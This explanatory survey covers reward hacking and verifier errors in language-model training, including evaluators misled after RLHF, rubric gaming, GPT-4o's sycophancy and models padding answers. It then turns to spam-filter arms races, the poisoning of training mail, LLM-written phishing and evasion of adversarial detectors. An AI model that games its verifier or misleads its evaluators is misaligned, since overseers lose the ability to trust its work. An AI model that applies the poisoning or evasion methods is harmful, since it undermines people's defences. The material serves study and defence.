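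Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to judge it and could consult the text. In the other, a model wrote a program, and computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to test it. RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but evaluators approved a larger share of their wrong answers. For questions about texts, approval of wrong answers rose from 47% to 70% with a reward model based on general chatbot preferences, and from 41% to 65% with one built for the task. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%.

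The trained models' arguments were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all three to five tests an evaluator wrote. During training, the reward for a program had depended on passing only the benchmark's two simplest tests. Wen and colleagues also trained models on the correct labels instead of imitated approval. Those models became more accurate, and evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose much less.

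*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* became a standard reference for the danger of RLHF, but its evidence is weaker than it first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never received the text the questions were about. The model in training received only the opening of the text, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. When they repeated the original training, the model learned to pick the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

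Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full text, switched to a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer model and the shortened text, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The first author of the original paper argued that shortening the text was justified because human judges in an earlier experiment had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people.

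Approval of wrong answers did rise for the models that Wen and colleagues trained, but this is weak evidence about RLHF in a sensible set-up. A model that can't find the right answer can only improve its presentation, which is also all that a reward model without access to the text can reward.

Evidence from deployed systems doesn't depend on this dispute. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model extremely sycophantic. It told users what they wanted to hear and would endorse their grandiose claims. Chandna and colleagues accept that production systems have learned to mislead people, but attribute this to training on feedback from users, which they distinguish from the judgements of paid annotators. A user may reward flattery that an annotator instructed to check the answer would mark down.

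### How selection picks up a verifier's errors

Automated verifiers make this process easier to examine, because researchers can score every answer twice, once with the verifier used in training and once with a better one. Suppose that a verifier's score $S$ is the answer's true quality $T$ plus an error $E$. Choosing the answer with the highest score favours high quality, but it also favours errors in the answer's favour. If quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve, with variances $\sigma_T^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$, an answer that scores $s$ points above average will on average be better by only

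$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2}\, s.$$

If the answers' true quality and the verifier's error have equal variance, an answer that scores 3 points above average is on average only 1.5 points better, and the other 1.5 points come from the verifier's error. Choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers instead of 10 makes this overestimate larger.

Selection still improves true quality in this example, because the errors are random and don't make answers worse. Real verifiers' errors tend to follow patterns. Suppose a verifier overrates long answers, and padding makes answers worse. The more a model pads its answers, the higher they score and the worse they get. Training compounds the problem, because if padded answers win in one batch, the model will write more of them in the next. The average size of a verifier's errors is therefore a poor guide to the harm they will do, which also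 depends on whether the model can reliably trigger them and whether doing so makes its answers worse.

### Checking with a panel the model never trained on

A computer can check the answer to a mathematics problem or test a program, but it can't check the answers to most medical and scientific questions in the same way. Developers therefore often train models on rubrics, which list what a good answer to a particular question should contain. A verifier model decides which items an answer satisfies, and the reward is the share of items satisfied, weighted by importance. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, this way, some with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and others with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models not used in the training, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude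 Opus 4.6, graded the same answers against the same rubrics.

Before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of rubric items in medicine and 76% in science. The strong verifier agreed on 92% in both. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the items the training verifier had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose over training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

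On HealthBench, a separate test of the quality of medical answers, the model trained with the weak verifier did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, although the verifier's scores kept rising. The model trained with the strong verifier was still improving when training ended.

Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They credited points that an answer never made, accepted text that was only roughly on the right subject, or accepted answers that met only part of a requirement. For example, if an item required a drug and the reason for choosing it, a verifier might accept an answer that only named the drug.

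A better verifier could not fix flaws in the rubrics themselves. Mahmoud and colleagues asked panel members to compare answers from before and after training with the strong medical verifier. The panel members preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of questions when judging by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78% when judging without it. The trained model's answers were more complete and made more claims, but more of those claims were wrong, and the answers were less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Selection for human agreement had changed the political chatbots in much the same way.

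The panel would have missed this if it had used only the rubrics. A held-out verifier can reveal only errors that it doesn't share with the training verifier, and the two can share a faulty instruction as easily as a faulty model. The panel members may also miss some of the same errors. They agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, which still leaves many disputed items. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so some of the differences between runs could be due to chance.

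Running three large models on every rubric item takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign that needed less. They had the model in training answer with the rubric in view, then calculated how probable the same answers would have been with the rubric hidden. The gap between the two probabilities narrows as the model learns to do what the rubric requires without seeing it. In every run, the gap followed the panel's scores closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and was narrowest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The weak verifiers' scores didn't reveal this peak, because they rose almost to the end.

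### Which errors do damage

Using a panel only improves the verifier. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a task where a program can compute the truth exactly. A set of access rules decides whether to allow or block a request, based on ten features such as the user's role and the tool requested. A small language model has to identify which features determined the decision. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can find every smallest set of features that would have been enough to determine the decision. The true score rewards an explanation for citing the features that mattered and penalises it for citing others.

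The researchers then trained a model against each of several damaged versions of the verifier for 150 steps, while separately tracking its true score with the exact verifier. The model's true score started at 0.73. The table shows its results after training, with a range for each version the researchers trained it against twice.

| What the verifier gets wrong | Verifier's own score | True score on unseen rules |
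|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.89–0.93 | 0.84–0.91 |
| Ignores irrelevant features if those cited are enough to settle the decision | 0.99–1.00 | 0.64–0.67 |
| Checks only that relevant features are present | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Checks the decision but not the reasons | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.35–0.52 | 0.65–0.68 |
| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.46 | 0.64 |
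| Lacks one of the access rules | 0.46–0.62 | 0.84–0.88 |
| Can't tell certain similar features apart | 0.96–0.98 | 0.81–0.84 |
| Uses a language model to read the explanation | 1.00 | 0.87 |

Training with the two verifiers that ignored irrelevant features led the model to pad its explanations. Late in training, it cited eight features when only three decided the case. The verifier that checked only the decision failed because the model already got nearly every decision right. All its explanations therefore received the same score, and 137 of the 150 training steps gave no learning signal. The same loss of signal stalls training in a contest when one side wins every round.

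The verifier's missing rule did little harm, because the verifier scored nearly everything too low but still ranked better explanations above worse ones. This kind of training compares answers to the same question, so the scores can be far off as long as their order is right. The language-model judge also ranked explanations well, and the model trained with it did about as well as those trained with the exact verifier.

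Arunkumar and colleagues describe random misreading as diluting the signal, which sounds milder than the results. At error rates of 15% and 30%, the model ended up worse than it started and about as badly off as the padding models. With ten features, though, a 15% error rate corrupts $1-0.85^{10}$, or about 80%, of all verdicts. The noisy verifiers' own scores were low enough to worry a developer, whereas the padding runs scored 0.99 or 1.00, as did the successful run with the language-model judge.

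Since the final score can't separate those cases, the researchers suggest testing the verifier before training. The test uses pairs of explanations whose true scores are known, and the developer counts how often the verifier prefers the worse one, with ties counting as half. They call the result the selection error. It was 50% for the verifier that checked only the decision, 21% for the one that ignored irrelevant features if the rest sufficed, and 4% or less for those with a missing rule. In the first set of experiments, the damage to the true score roughly followed

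$$\text{damage} \approx \beta \, s \, u,$$

where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of training steps that had any effect. The factor $\beta$ was 2.3 times as large for verifiers that tended to score explanations too high as for those that tended to score them too low. An overgenerous verifier rewards a bad habit that the model can take up, while a harsh one mostly wastes good answers.

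When the team rebuilt the experiment with different software and a second model, the effects went in the same direction but were smaller. Ignoring irrelevant features had reduced scores by about 0.22 in the first experiments, but reduced them by only 0.02 to 0.10 in the second. None of the explanations the team tested accounted for the difference. One result suggests that a model must be good enough to exploit an error. When the second model had a starting score of 0.67, it lost almost nothing to the padding verifier. After more preparatory training raised its starting score to 0.76, it lost 0.09 to the same verifier.

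### Why the training record can't reveal the hacks

Arunkumar and colleagues could see the damage because they had the exact answer beside every score. A developer normally has only the training record, which holds the questions, answers, verdicts and the state of the model at every step. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that even a complete record is not enough to reveal the damage. RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) is training that uses automatic checks. They consider a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some incorrect ones, which they call hacks.

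The proof compares a world in which every accepted answer is correct with one in which some accepted answers are hacks. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, so the model receives the same rewards, changes in the same way and writes the same answers. The two records are therefore identical, and any alarm based only on the record goes off equally often in both worlds. No method that uses only the record can be guaranteed to reduce hacks without also reducing correct answers, because the two groups could be swapped without changing the record.

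Researchers demonstrated the problem with a small language model that had to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each question came with a hint that had those two right and the rest wrong. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new questions, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then repeated the training with audits that checked whether accepted answers were correct. They used the audit results to train the model away from the hacks they found, adjusting this correction so that it would not slow the rise in acceptance. When they audited a quarter of accepted answers, 95.2% of the final answers were correct. Auditing all of them raised this only to 97.2%.

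That worked because the hacks were all of one simple kind, so even a small sample contained plenty of examples. Catching rare or varied hacks would take more audits. The labels also have to be right, which is harder to ensure for medical advice than for digits.

The warning sign that Mahmoud and colleagues found is consistent with the proof. It needs no outside judge, but it uses the model's own reading of the rubric as well as the verdicts. It works if that reading is better than the verifier's, as it seems to have been with GPT-4o-mini. A model that misread the rubric in the same way as its verifier would give no warning. The proof rules out a guarantee for every possible case, but a developer who knows something about how a particular verifier fails can still do better than chance.

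### When optimising for acceptance still improves truth

None of this makes acceptance useless as a target. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 300 are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the others. Keeping only the accepted answers leaves 270 correct and 140 incorrect, so the correct share rises from 30% to 66%. Now suppose the model's wrong answers are so well presented that the verifier accepts 95% of them. The accepted answers then include 270 correct and 665 incorrect ones, and the correct share falls slightly, to 29%. Choosing among a model's answers improves truth only if

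$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{accepted}) > P(\text{true}),$$

where both probabilities refer to the answers that this model actually produces. A verifier's accuracy on somebody else's test set doesn't settle the matter.

Training also changes which answers the model produces. Let $p$ be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are hacks. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, the model is right with probability $p(1-q)$. Writing $\dot p$ and $\dot q$ for the rates at which the two shares change, Moya and colleagues' condition for correctness to rise is

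$$(1-q)\,\dot p > p\,\dot q.$$

The left side is the gain from having more answers accepted, and the right side is the loss from a larger share of those answers being hacks. If acceptance rises from 40% to 60% and hacks start at 30% of accepted answers, the model is right more often as long as the final share of hacks is below about 53%.

The condition is easier to meet when the model can find the truth. In the reading task that Chandna and colleagues repaired, the reward model still learned from general chatbot preferences, which are far from a perfect test of truth. Accuracy rose anyway once both models had the full text, presumably because they could now find the correct answers, which were easier to argue for. In political persuasion, by contrast, listeners responded about equally to accurate and inaccurate claims, so making more claims of either kind increased persuasion.

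Hacks can also be self-reinforcing, because training strengthens any answer that the model already gives and the verifier accepts. A simple model might have only three possible answers, each with its own adjustable weight: one correct, one a hack and one that the verifier rejects. Moya and colleagues' equations imply that the hack in such a model becomes more common relative to the correct answer whenever it is already the more common of the two. In their simulations the answers shared weights, so making correct answers more likely could also make hacks more likely, and hacks began to take over at a smaller share. When hacks began as 10% of accepted answers, correctness rose along with the reward. When they began as half, correctness fell throughout. At 30% it rose at first and then fell, so a developer who checked the answers only early in training would have found them improving.

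## What spam filtering shows about a long arms race

Email spam offers more than 25 years of evidence on how such a contest develops when both sides have money at stake. Spam grew from about 10% of all email in 1998 to as much as 80% in 2007, but only a small fraction reached an inbox, and most users found it no worse than annoying. Users' experience stayed stable even as spammers and filter developers kept changing their methods.

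### Hotmail's early filters

Microsoft trained its first spam filter on email that 20 users had collected and labelled by hand, then left it unchanged for many months. The filter kept working because spam hardly changed either, and words such as "free" and "money" remained good signs of it. Once filters became common, spammers learned which words to avoid and which innocent ones to add. Microsoft then had to retrain its filter far more often, so its email service, Hotmail, began asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message they had received as spam or good.

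Two tricks from that period hid words from the filter while leaving them readable to the recipient. The first, writing ordinary letters as numeric codes, appeared in 5% of spam sent to Hotmail in 2003 and had vanished by 2004, after filters began to detect it. A simple rule was enough because legitimate senders almost never encode ordinary letters. The second, splitting words with invisible markup, rose from 7% to 15% over the same period. Spammers could do this in many ways, some of them hard to detect.

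Spammers could adapt quickly because they could open Hotmail accounts. They sent test messages to these accounts until one got through, and some kept watching the accounts and changing their methods during a mailing. Some new filtering techniques worked well on years of archived spam, but spammers adapted to them within a week of deployment. Archived spam doesn't change in response to a filter, so testing on it can only show how the filter would do against spammers who don't adapt.

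In 2007, even the people who built these filters were unsure whether spam was getting harder to catch or spammers were only rotating between techniques. Filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on spam a few weeks older, so the mail was changing. But when researchers ran old and new kinds of filter on old and new mail, the age of the mail made no material difference to the results. Rotation would produce this pattern, because each period's spam would differ from the last without being harder to learn. Dalvi and colleagues' simulated spammer rotated in much this way, repeatedly adding and dropping the same innocent words.

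### Old filters on new spam

To separate the two explanations, researchers need filters and spam from many different years. In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) used SpamAssassin, a free filter with hundreds of rules. Each rule adds points to a message that has a particular feature of spam, and a message with enough points counts as spam. The researchers ran each of six releases from 2002 to 2009 on 2.2 million messages dated from 1998 to 2010, so every release was tested on spam from before and after it came out. The messages came from spam traps, email addresses that exist only to attract spam. The researchers switched off rules that needed outside information, such as lists of known spam sources, because they couldn't reconstruct what those lists had contained in earlier years.

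For each message, they then recorded which release matched the most rules. Every release except the oldest, which had no earlier release to be compared with, did best on spam from the year before it came out. Version 3.2.0, released in January 2007, was the best match for more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but less than 30% of the spam from 2007.

These figures compare the releases with one another, so they don't mean that version 3.2.0 caught only 30% of spam in 2007. A peak in the previous year also doesn't prove that spammers reacted to the release. Developers write rules by studying recent spam, so the rules will fit past spam better than future spam even if no spammer ever reads them. But other evidence suggests that spammers did react. The 2009 release would have been the best filter for several earlier years as well, though not for 2006. Spam from 2006 apparently had peculiarities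 that version 3.2.0 targeted and that many spammers dropped once it was out.

Some spammers didn't adapt at all. In 2010, an older filter release was a better match than the newest one for 40% of spam. Guerra and colleagues suggest that some senders relied on old bulk-mail software or still believed in old tricks. A filter developer therefore faces many opponents at different stages, and a filter that targets only the most advanced may let the others' spam through again.

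SpamAssassin shows signs of this kind of forgetting. When the researchers grouped messages by which releases caught them, one group made up 11% of the messages and came mostly from before 2002. Version 3.2.0 caught a third of this group, but the 2009 release caught almost none. For the 2009 release, the developers had removed 253 of the previous version's 636 rules and added only 92. Removing unused rules made sense while that kind of spam was rare, but by 2010 such spam had begun to increase slightly. Guerra and colleagues propose combining old and new filters, which would serve the same purpose as an archive of past opponents in training.

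### Which tactics die out

In 2006 Pu and Webb distinguished between *extinction*, in which spammers eventually abandon a tactic, and *co-existence*, in which they keep using it although filters detect it. Irwin and Friedman formally defined both patterns in *Spam Construction Trends* and repeated the analysis on 169,274 messages. Guerra and colleagues measured how common each tactic was before and after SpamAssassin began to detect it, and found clear examples of both patterns.

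| Feature of the message | Share of spam before detection | Share after detection |
|---|---|---|
| Fake Outlook message identifier | 23% | 1% |
| Subject line in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer gives a name made of four numbers | 2% | 9% |

A tactic can survive detection because a SpamAssassin rule only adds points to a message's score, so a message with one suspicious feature may still fall below the threshold. Cost probably matters too. A spammer can stop using capitals for free, but half of the ten persistent features that Guerra and colleagues list concern how the sending computer identifies itself, and several of these are typical of home computers. Spammers were then renting infected home computers in large numbers, and the savings may well have outweighed the loss of messages to filters.

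Guerra and colleagues cite a 2004 analysis in which Sullivan concluded that the volatility of spam was a myth. Sullivan reduced the SpamAssassin results for 2,500 messages to two underlying dimensions. One stayed constant over time and captured 70% of the information, while the other changed and captured 16%. The sample was small. The finding is also compatible with rapid change in individual tricks, because a spammer who changes the disguise every week may still be selling the same product.

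### Signals that cost money to fake

Spammers could change their wording for free, so defenders turned to features that cost money to change. The first was the sender's IP address, the number that identifies a computer on the internet. Email services blocked addresses known to send spam, and spammers switched to new ones. Most blocklists were updated hourly, so some spammers bought enough bandwidth to send tens of millions of messages from one address before the next update. Others rented infected computers, at one point for about \$3 each per month. Blocking didn't stop them, but it added a running cost to every campaign. It also blocked mail from legitimate senders who had inherited a blocked address or shared one with a spammer.

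The next step was domain authentication, which lets a receiving server check that a message really came from the domain in its address, such as amazon.com. When one such system, SenderID, appeared in 2004, spammers adopted it faster than legitimate senders did. They registered new domains and truthfully proved that their mail came from those domains. Authentication became useful when combined with reputation. Once senders couldn't use each other's domains, a filter could learn which domains had a long record of sending wanted mail. A spammer can buy a domain in minutes, but building such a record takes time, and sending spam destroys it.

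Some designers wanted to burden senders directly by making them pay a small sum or have their computers solve a puzzle for each message. These schemes were hard to introduce because they would work only if most people used them, and few people had a reason to go first.

Fraudsters can also evade blocking by using many identities. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.9 million phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving up money or passwords, from June 2025 to June 2026. The attached PDFs contained 44,344 different phone numbers, and the ten most common appeared in only 10.7% of the PDFs that had a number, so blocking individual numbers would achieve little. The scam itself varied much less. Nearly two-thirds of the PDFs combined a false invoice, a request to phone or otherwise make contact offline, and the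 name of a private company. Park and colleagues suggest that filters look for such combinations as well as for particular numbers, links and brands.

### Poisoned training mail

Frequent retraining helps a filter keep up with new tactics, but it also lets attackers influence what the filter learns. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) demonstrated this on SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads. The attacker sends messages stuffed with ordinary words. Recipients correctly label these messages as spam, and at the next retraining the filter learns to treat the words as signs of spam. It then flags legitimate mail that contains them.

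The mechanism is easy to see in the filter's arithmetic. Apart from an adjustment for words with little data, SpamBayes gives each word $w$ the score

$$\frac{s_w}{s_w + h_w},$$

where $s_w$ is the share of spam messages that contain the word and $h_w$ is the share of legitimate messages that do. Suppose a supplier's name appears in 10 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 1 of 5,000 spam messages. Its score is about 0.09, which is strong evidence that a message is legitimate. If the attacker adds 101 spam messages containing the name, the score rises to about 0.91. A very common word would move much less, so the damage falls mainly on the rarer words that make a person's mail recognisable.

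In the experiment, an attacker who supplied 1% of the training messages made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. But each attack message contained up to 90,000 words, so the attack was larger than the 1% figure suggests. When the attacker supplied 2% of the messages, those messages contained more than six times as many words as all the other training mail. An email service could probably spot such long messages, though Nelson and colleagues point out that attackers could adjust them in response.

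A narrower attack needs far fewer words. An attacker who wants to block one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, can send spam containing words likely to appear in that message. When the attacker sent 300 such emails and guessed only 30% of the words correctly, the attack changed the filter's verdict on 60% of the targeted messages.

As a defence, the researchers trained small filters with and without each new message, and rejected the message if including it made the filter much worse at classifying other mail. In a preliminary test, this removed every dictionary-style attack message and no ordinary spam. It failed against the narrower attack, which targets only a message that hasn't arrived yet and so has little effect on how the filter classifies existing mail.

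All the labels were correct in both attacks, so checking them more carefully would not have helped. The same weakness could affect a fact-checker that retrains on false claims it has caught. An opponent who expected an accurate report about a scandal could flood the fact-checker in advance with obvious falsehoods about the same people and places. The fact-checker might then learn to distrust any claim about them, including the accurate report.

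### Spam written by language models

Language models have made new wordings much easier to produce. Researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda studied malicious emails that Barracuda had caught. They calibrated three detectors of machine-written text on emails from before ChatGPT, which people had almost certainly written. By April 2025, on their conservative estimate, language models were writing at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the emails that impersonate business contacts to obtain money. The lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly used the models to remove errors and improve the writing, and had not changed their strategies. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) adds that attackers appear to be testing different wordings to see which get past defences and attract more clicks,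 as advertisers do. Hotmail's early spammers also tested wordings, using test accounts, but had to write the variants themselves.

The high block rates reported by email providers can hide serious failures. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) cites reports that Gmail and Yahoo each stop 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. If 99% of incoming spam is crude and a filter stops all of it, the filter can let through a tenth of the rest and still reach 99.9%.

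Independent tests have found larger gaps. *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) tested Gmail's filter and several others on 1,200 emails, before and after a language model rephrased the phishing messages. Gmail missed 11 of the original phishing emails, 41 after simple rephrasing, and 117 when the model also had examples to work from. It wrongly flagged 27 legitimate emails each time. SpamAssassin did worse in a separate test, letting through up to 73.7% of spam that a language model had modified at a cost of 0.17 cents per email. Replacing words from a dictionary got at most 0.4% through. None of these rewrites needed to change what the sender wanted from the recipient, so the filters failed the part of truth-tracking that requires a verdict to stay the same when only the wording changes.

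Defenders have language models too. Among the detectors in *Next-Generation Phishing*, GPT-4 had the highest accuracy on both original and rephrased emails. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by now an old model, classified 381 emails with 97.25% accuracy and flagged no legitimate ones. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a fixed set of emails. Spammers who could send test messages to such a filter might find its weak points, as they did at Hotmail.

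*EvoMail* (2025) describes a detector that trains in rounds against a generator of new evasion tactics. The paper compares it with three other detectors on artificial emails in three phases, from simple templates to AI-written phishing. Between the first and last phases, the ROC-AUC of a standard language-model classifier fell from 95.1% to 88.1%, while EvoMail's fell from 96.4% to 91.7%. Training against a generator seems to have slowed the decline without stopping it, though artificial phases are a poor substitute for real opponents.

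Cheap text also weakens filters' long-standing practice of comparing new messages with known spam, which works best when thousands of people receive nearly the same email. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent test phishing emails to about 7,700 people as part of a university's security training. A language model wrote some of the emails individually, using whatever a web search for the recipient's address turned up. Of the people who received these, 10.0% clicked the link, compared with 3.9% for generic emails. Generic emails written by a model did no better than those written by people, so the gain came from the personal details. Emails that people had personalised by hand did best, at 24.2%, but the automated ones cost only about \$0.03 each. The experiment measured clicks, not whether emails got past filters,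 but individually written emails also give a similarity filter less to match.

Park and colleagues' collection shows that much of the evasion in current phishing has little to do with better prose. Senders still insert invisible characters inside words, more than 20 years after spammers used a version of that trick against Hotmail's filters. Many also put the message where a text filter doesn't scan. Among the emails with a PDF attached, 79% told the victim what to do only in the PDF. Spammers did something similar with images in the 2000s. In *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics*, Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found ten kinds of disguise in 386 phishing emails. Senders often combined them, for example by putting text in an image and misusing the email's multi-part format.

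Park and colleagues also compared their emails with an older collection that covers 2015 to 2025. In false invoices, requests to phone or make other offline contact rose from 6.7% of emails in 2015 to 46.9% in 2025, overtaking links for the first time. Scammers probably prefer phone calls because they leave no link for a filter to inspect, though the data can't establish the motive. Among emails about a supposed problem with the victim's account, 90% to 99% asked for a click on a link in every year, although their vocabulary shifted from full mailboxes to cloud storage. If filters had made links useless, these scams would presumably have moved away from them too. Tactics can apparently stay the same for a decade in one kind of scam and change within a year in another.

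### What carries over to fact-checking

Parts of this history should apply to fact-checkers with little change. A persuader can probe a public fact-checker just as spammers probed Hotmail, and good results on archived claims will then be a poor guide to how the fact-checker performs the following week. A fact-checker that reads only text will also miss a false claim in an image or video.

Hard-to-fake signals carry over less well to fact-checking. An email service can block everything from an infected computer, because its owner probably didn't mean to send any of it. A fact-checker that rejected every claim from an unreliable source would catch many falsehoods, but it would also reject the source's true claims, so it wouldn't be truth-tracking. In model training there is often no outside source to judge, only an answer. The closest equivalent to a hard-to-fake signal is independent evidence.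 Rewording a claim about the Malaysian plover is easy, but planting the same false incubation period in a field guide, a museum database and several ornithologists' published records would take a great deal of work. Editing one Wikipedia page would take much less, so the protection depends on which evidence the fact-checker uses.

A phishing email also has to give its victim some way to respond, such as a link, phone number or payment address, and a filter can look for that. A false claim doesn't need to include anything of the kind, because it succeeds once the reader believes it.

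Spam filtering differs from fact-checking most in its labels. Hotmail could retrain on volunteers' answers because recipients are the best judges of whether they wanted a message, though the line between spam and valid mail is partly a matter of taste. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) found that two language models, Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemini-3.1-Pro, detected phishing well but struggled to separate spam from valid mail. Phishing is closer to fact-checking, since its victims are by definition poor judges of it. But the company named on a false invoice can confirm that it never sent it, while many claims about the world have no such authority to ask.

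Readers can't tell whether a claim is true just by looking at it, and neither could the listeners in Hackenburg and colleagues' political conversations. If 100,000 volunteers labelled claims every day, their labels would mostly record what people find believable, and a verifier retrained on them would learn to approve whatever a good persuader writes.

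## What research on detectors under attack has shown

Spammers who tested messages on their own Hotmail accounts were adaptive attackers, and they quickly got past filters that had done well on archived spam. Researchers have since measured the same drop in detector performance in controlled experiments, first with images and then with text.

A detector can score much better against a fixed attacker than against an adaptive one. Suppose there are 100 ways to word a message, and a detector catches 98 of them. A fixed attacker that picks a wording at random has a 2% chance of getting through. An adaptive attacker keeps trying until it finds one of the other two wordings, then reuses it, and from then on the detector catches nothing. The score against a fixed attacker is an average over many wordings, while the score against an adaptive one depends on the worst case and how hard it is to find.

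### Ten detectors of altered images

An image classifier, a program that labels pictures, can mislabel a picture that has been changed too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example. Attempts to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly kept failing, so several teams tried the seemingly easier task of detecting and rejecting them.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from seven papers. They considered an attacker unaware of the detector, one who knew the method but had no access to the trained detector, and one who knew everything about it. Six methods did much worse than their designers had believed even against the unaware attacker, because the designers had tested them on weak attacks. The fully informed attacker beat all ten.

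One method caught 98.5% of the unaware attacker's altered images of handwritten digits. The informed attacker succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger on average. The best method, which added randomness to the classifier, forced the attacker to make changes about five times as large on colour photographs, but people still couldn't see them. Secrecy didn't protect this method much either, because on digits, 90% of the attacks developed against one copy also fooled another copy trained on different data.

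Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack on the randomised method failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. Their redesigned attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped at the first attempt, the method would have looked fairly robust. A test against an adaptive attacker can therefore show that a detector is weak, but a good result may only mean that the attacker didn't try hard enough.

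### Why detection is not a shortcut

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that rejecting altered images is not much easier than working out what they originally showed. In the paper, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an image. It is robust at distance $\epsilon$ for an image if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within that distance. Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects an image and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$.

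The construction is short. Suppose an attacker turns $x$ into $\hat{x}$, at most $\epsilon/2$ away. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, the new classifier copies its label. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ until it finds one that the detector accepts, and copies that label. The search can't fail, because $x$ itself is within range and the detector accepts it. Whatever image $x'$ the search finds,

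$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon,$$

so $x'$ lies in the region where the detector never gives a wrong label.

The proof requires a measure of distance under which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. It also requires the detector to label unaltered images correctly, which excludes a detector that rejects everything. The search could take impossibly long, so the theorem doesn't provide a practical classifier. But the new classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr cites evidence that robust classifiers are limited by a lack of data rather than computing power, so even a slow classifier would be surprising if it were far more robust than any existing one.

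This gives a quick check on claims of easy detection. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors and found that 12 of them implied classifiers far better than the best then known. The designers of one detector reported 75% accuracy against changes of up to 2.9 units in small colour photographs. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45 units, where the best real one reached 30%. The designers are more likely to have overestimated their detector than to have made a huge breakthrough without noticing, since most of the 14 teams had tested only fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke a number of the detectors. Where researchers had *proved* how robust their systems were, the results for detection and classification agreed closely, at 37% and 39% in one comparison.

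The theorem doesn't apply directly to factual claims. The number of changed words is a true distance, but adding "not" to a claim changes the correct verdict, so a verifier that judged both versions correctly would not meet the definition of robustness. The check is still a useful rule of thumb. If a developer reports that a system reliably spots manipulated claims, but no system can reliably judge whether those claims are true, the test was most likely too easy.

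### A limit on judging text alone

Much of the research on text detectors under attack concerns programs that try to tell machine writing from human writing. Developers have spent several years defending them against attackers, and the results show how reliable a judgement based on wording alone can be, although these programs don't judge truth. Some measure how predictable each word is to a language model, because models tend to choose likely words. Others are classifiers trained on labelled examples.

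Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a limit on how well any detector of AI-generated text, existing or future, can perform. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. Any yes-or-no test of a text has a gap between the share of machine texts that pass and the share of human texts that pass, and TV is the largest gap that any possible test can achieve. If 60% of machine texts and 40% of human texts contain a certain phrase, and the two groups don't differ in any other way, TV is 0.2. TV is 0 when the groups are identical and 1 when they have no text in common.

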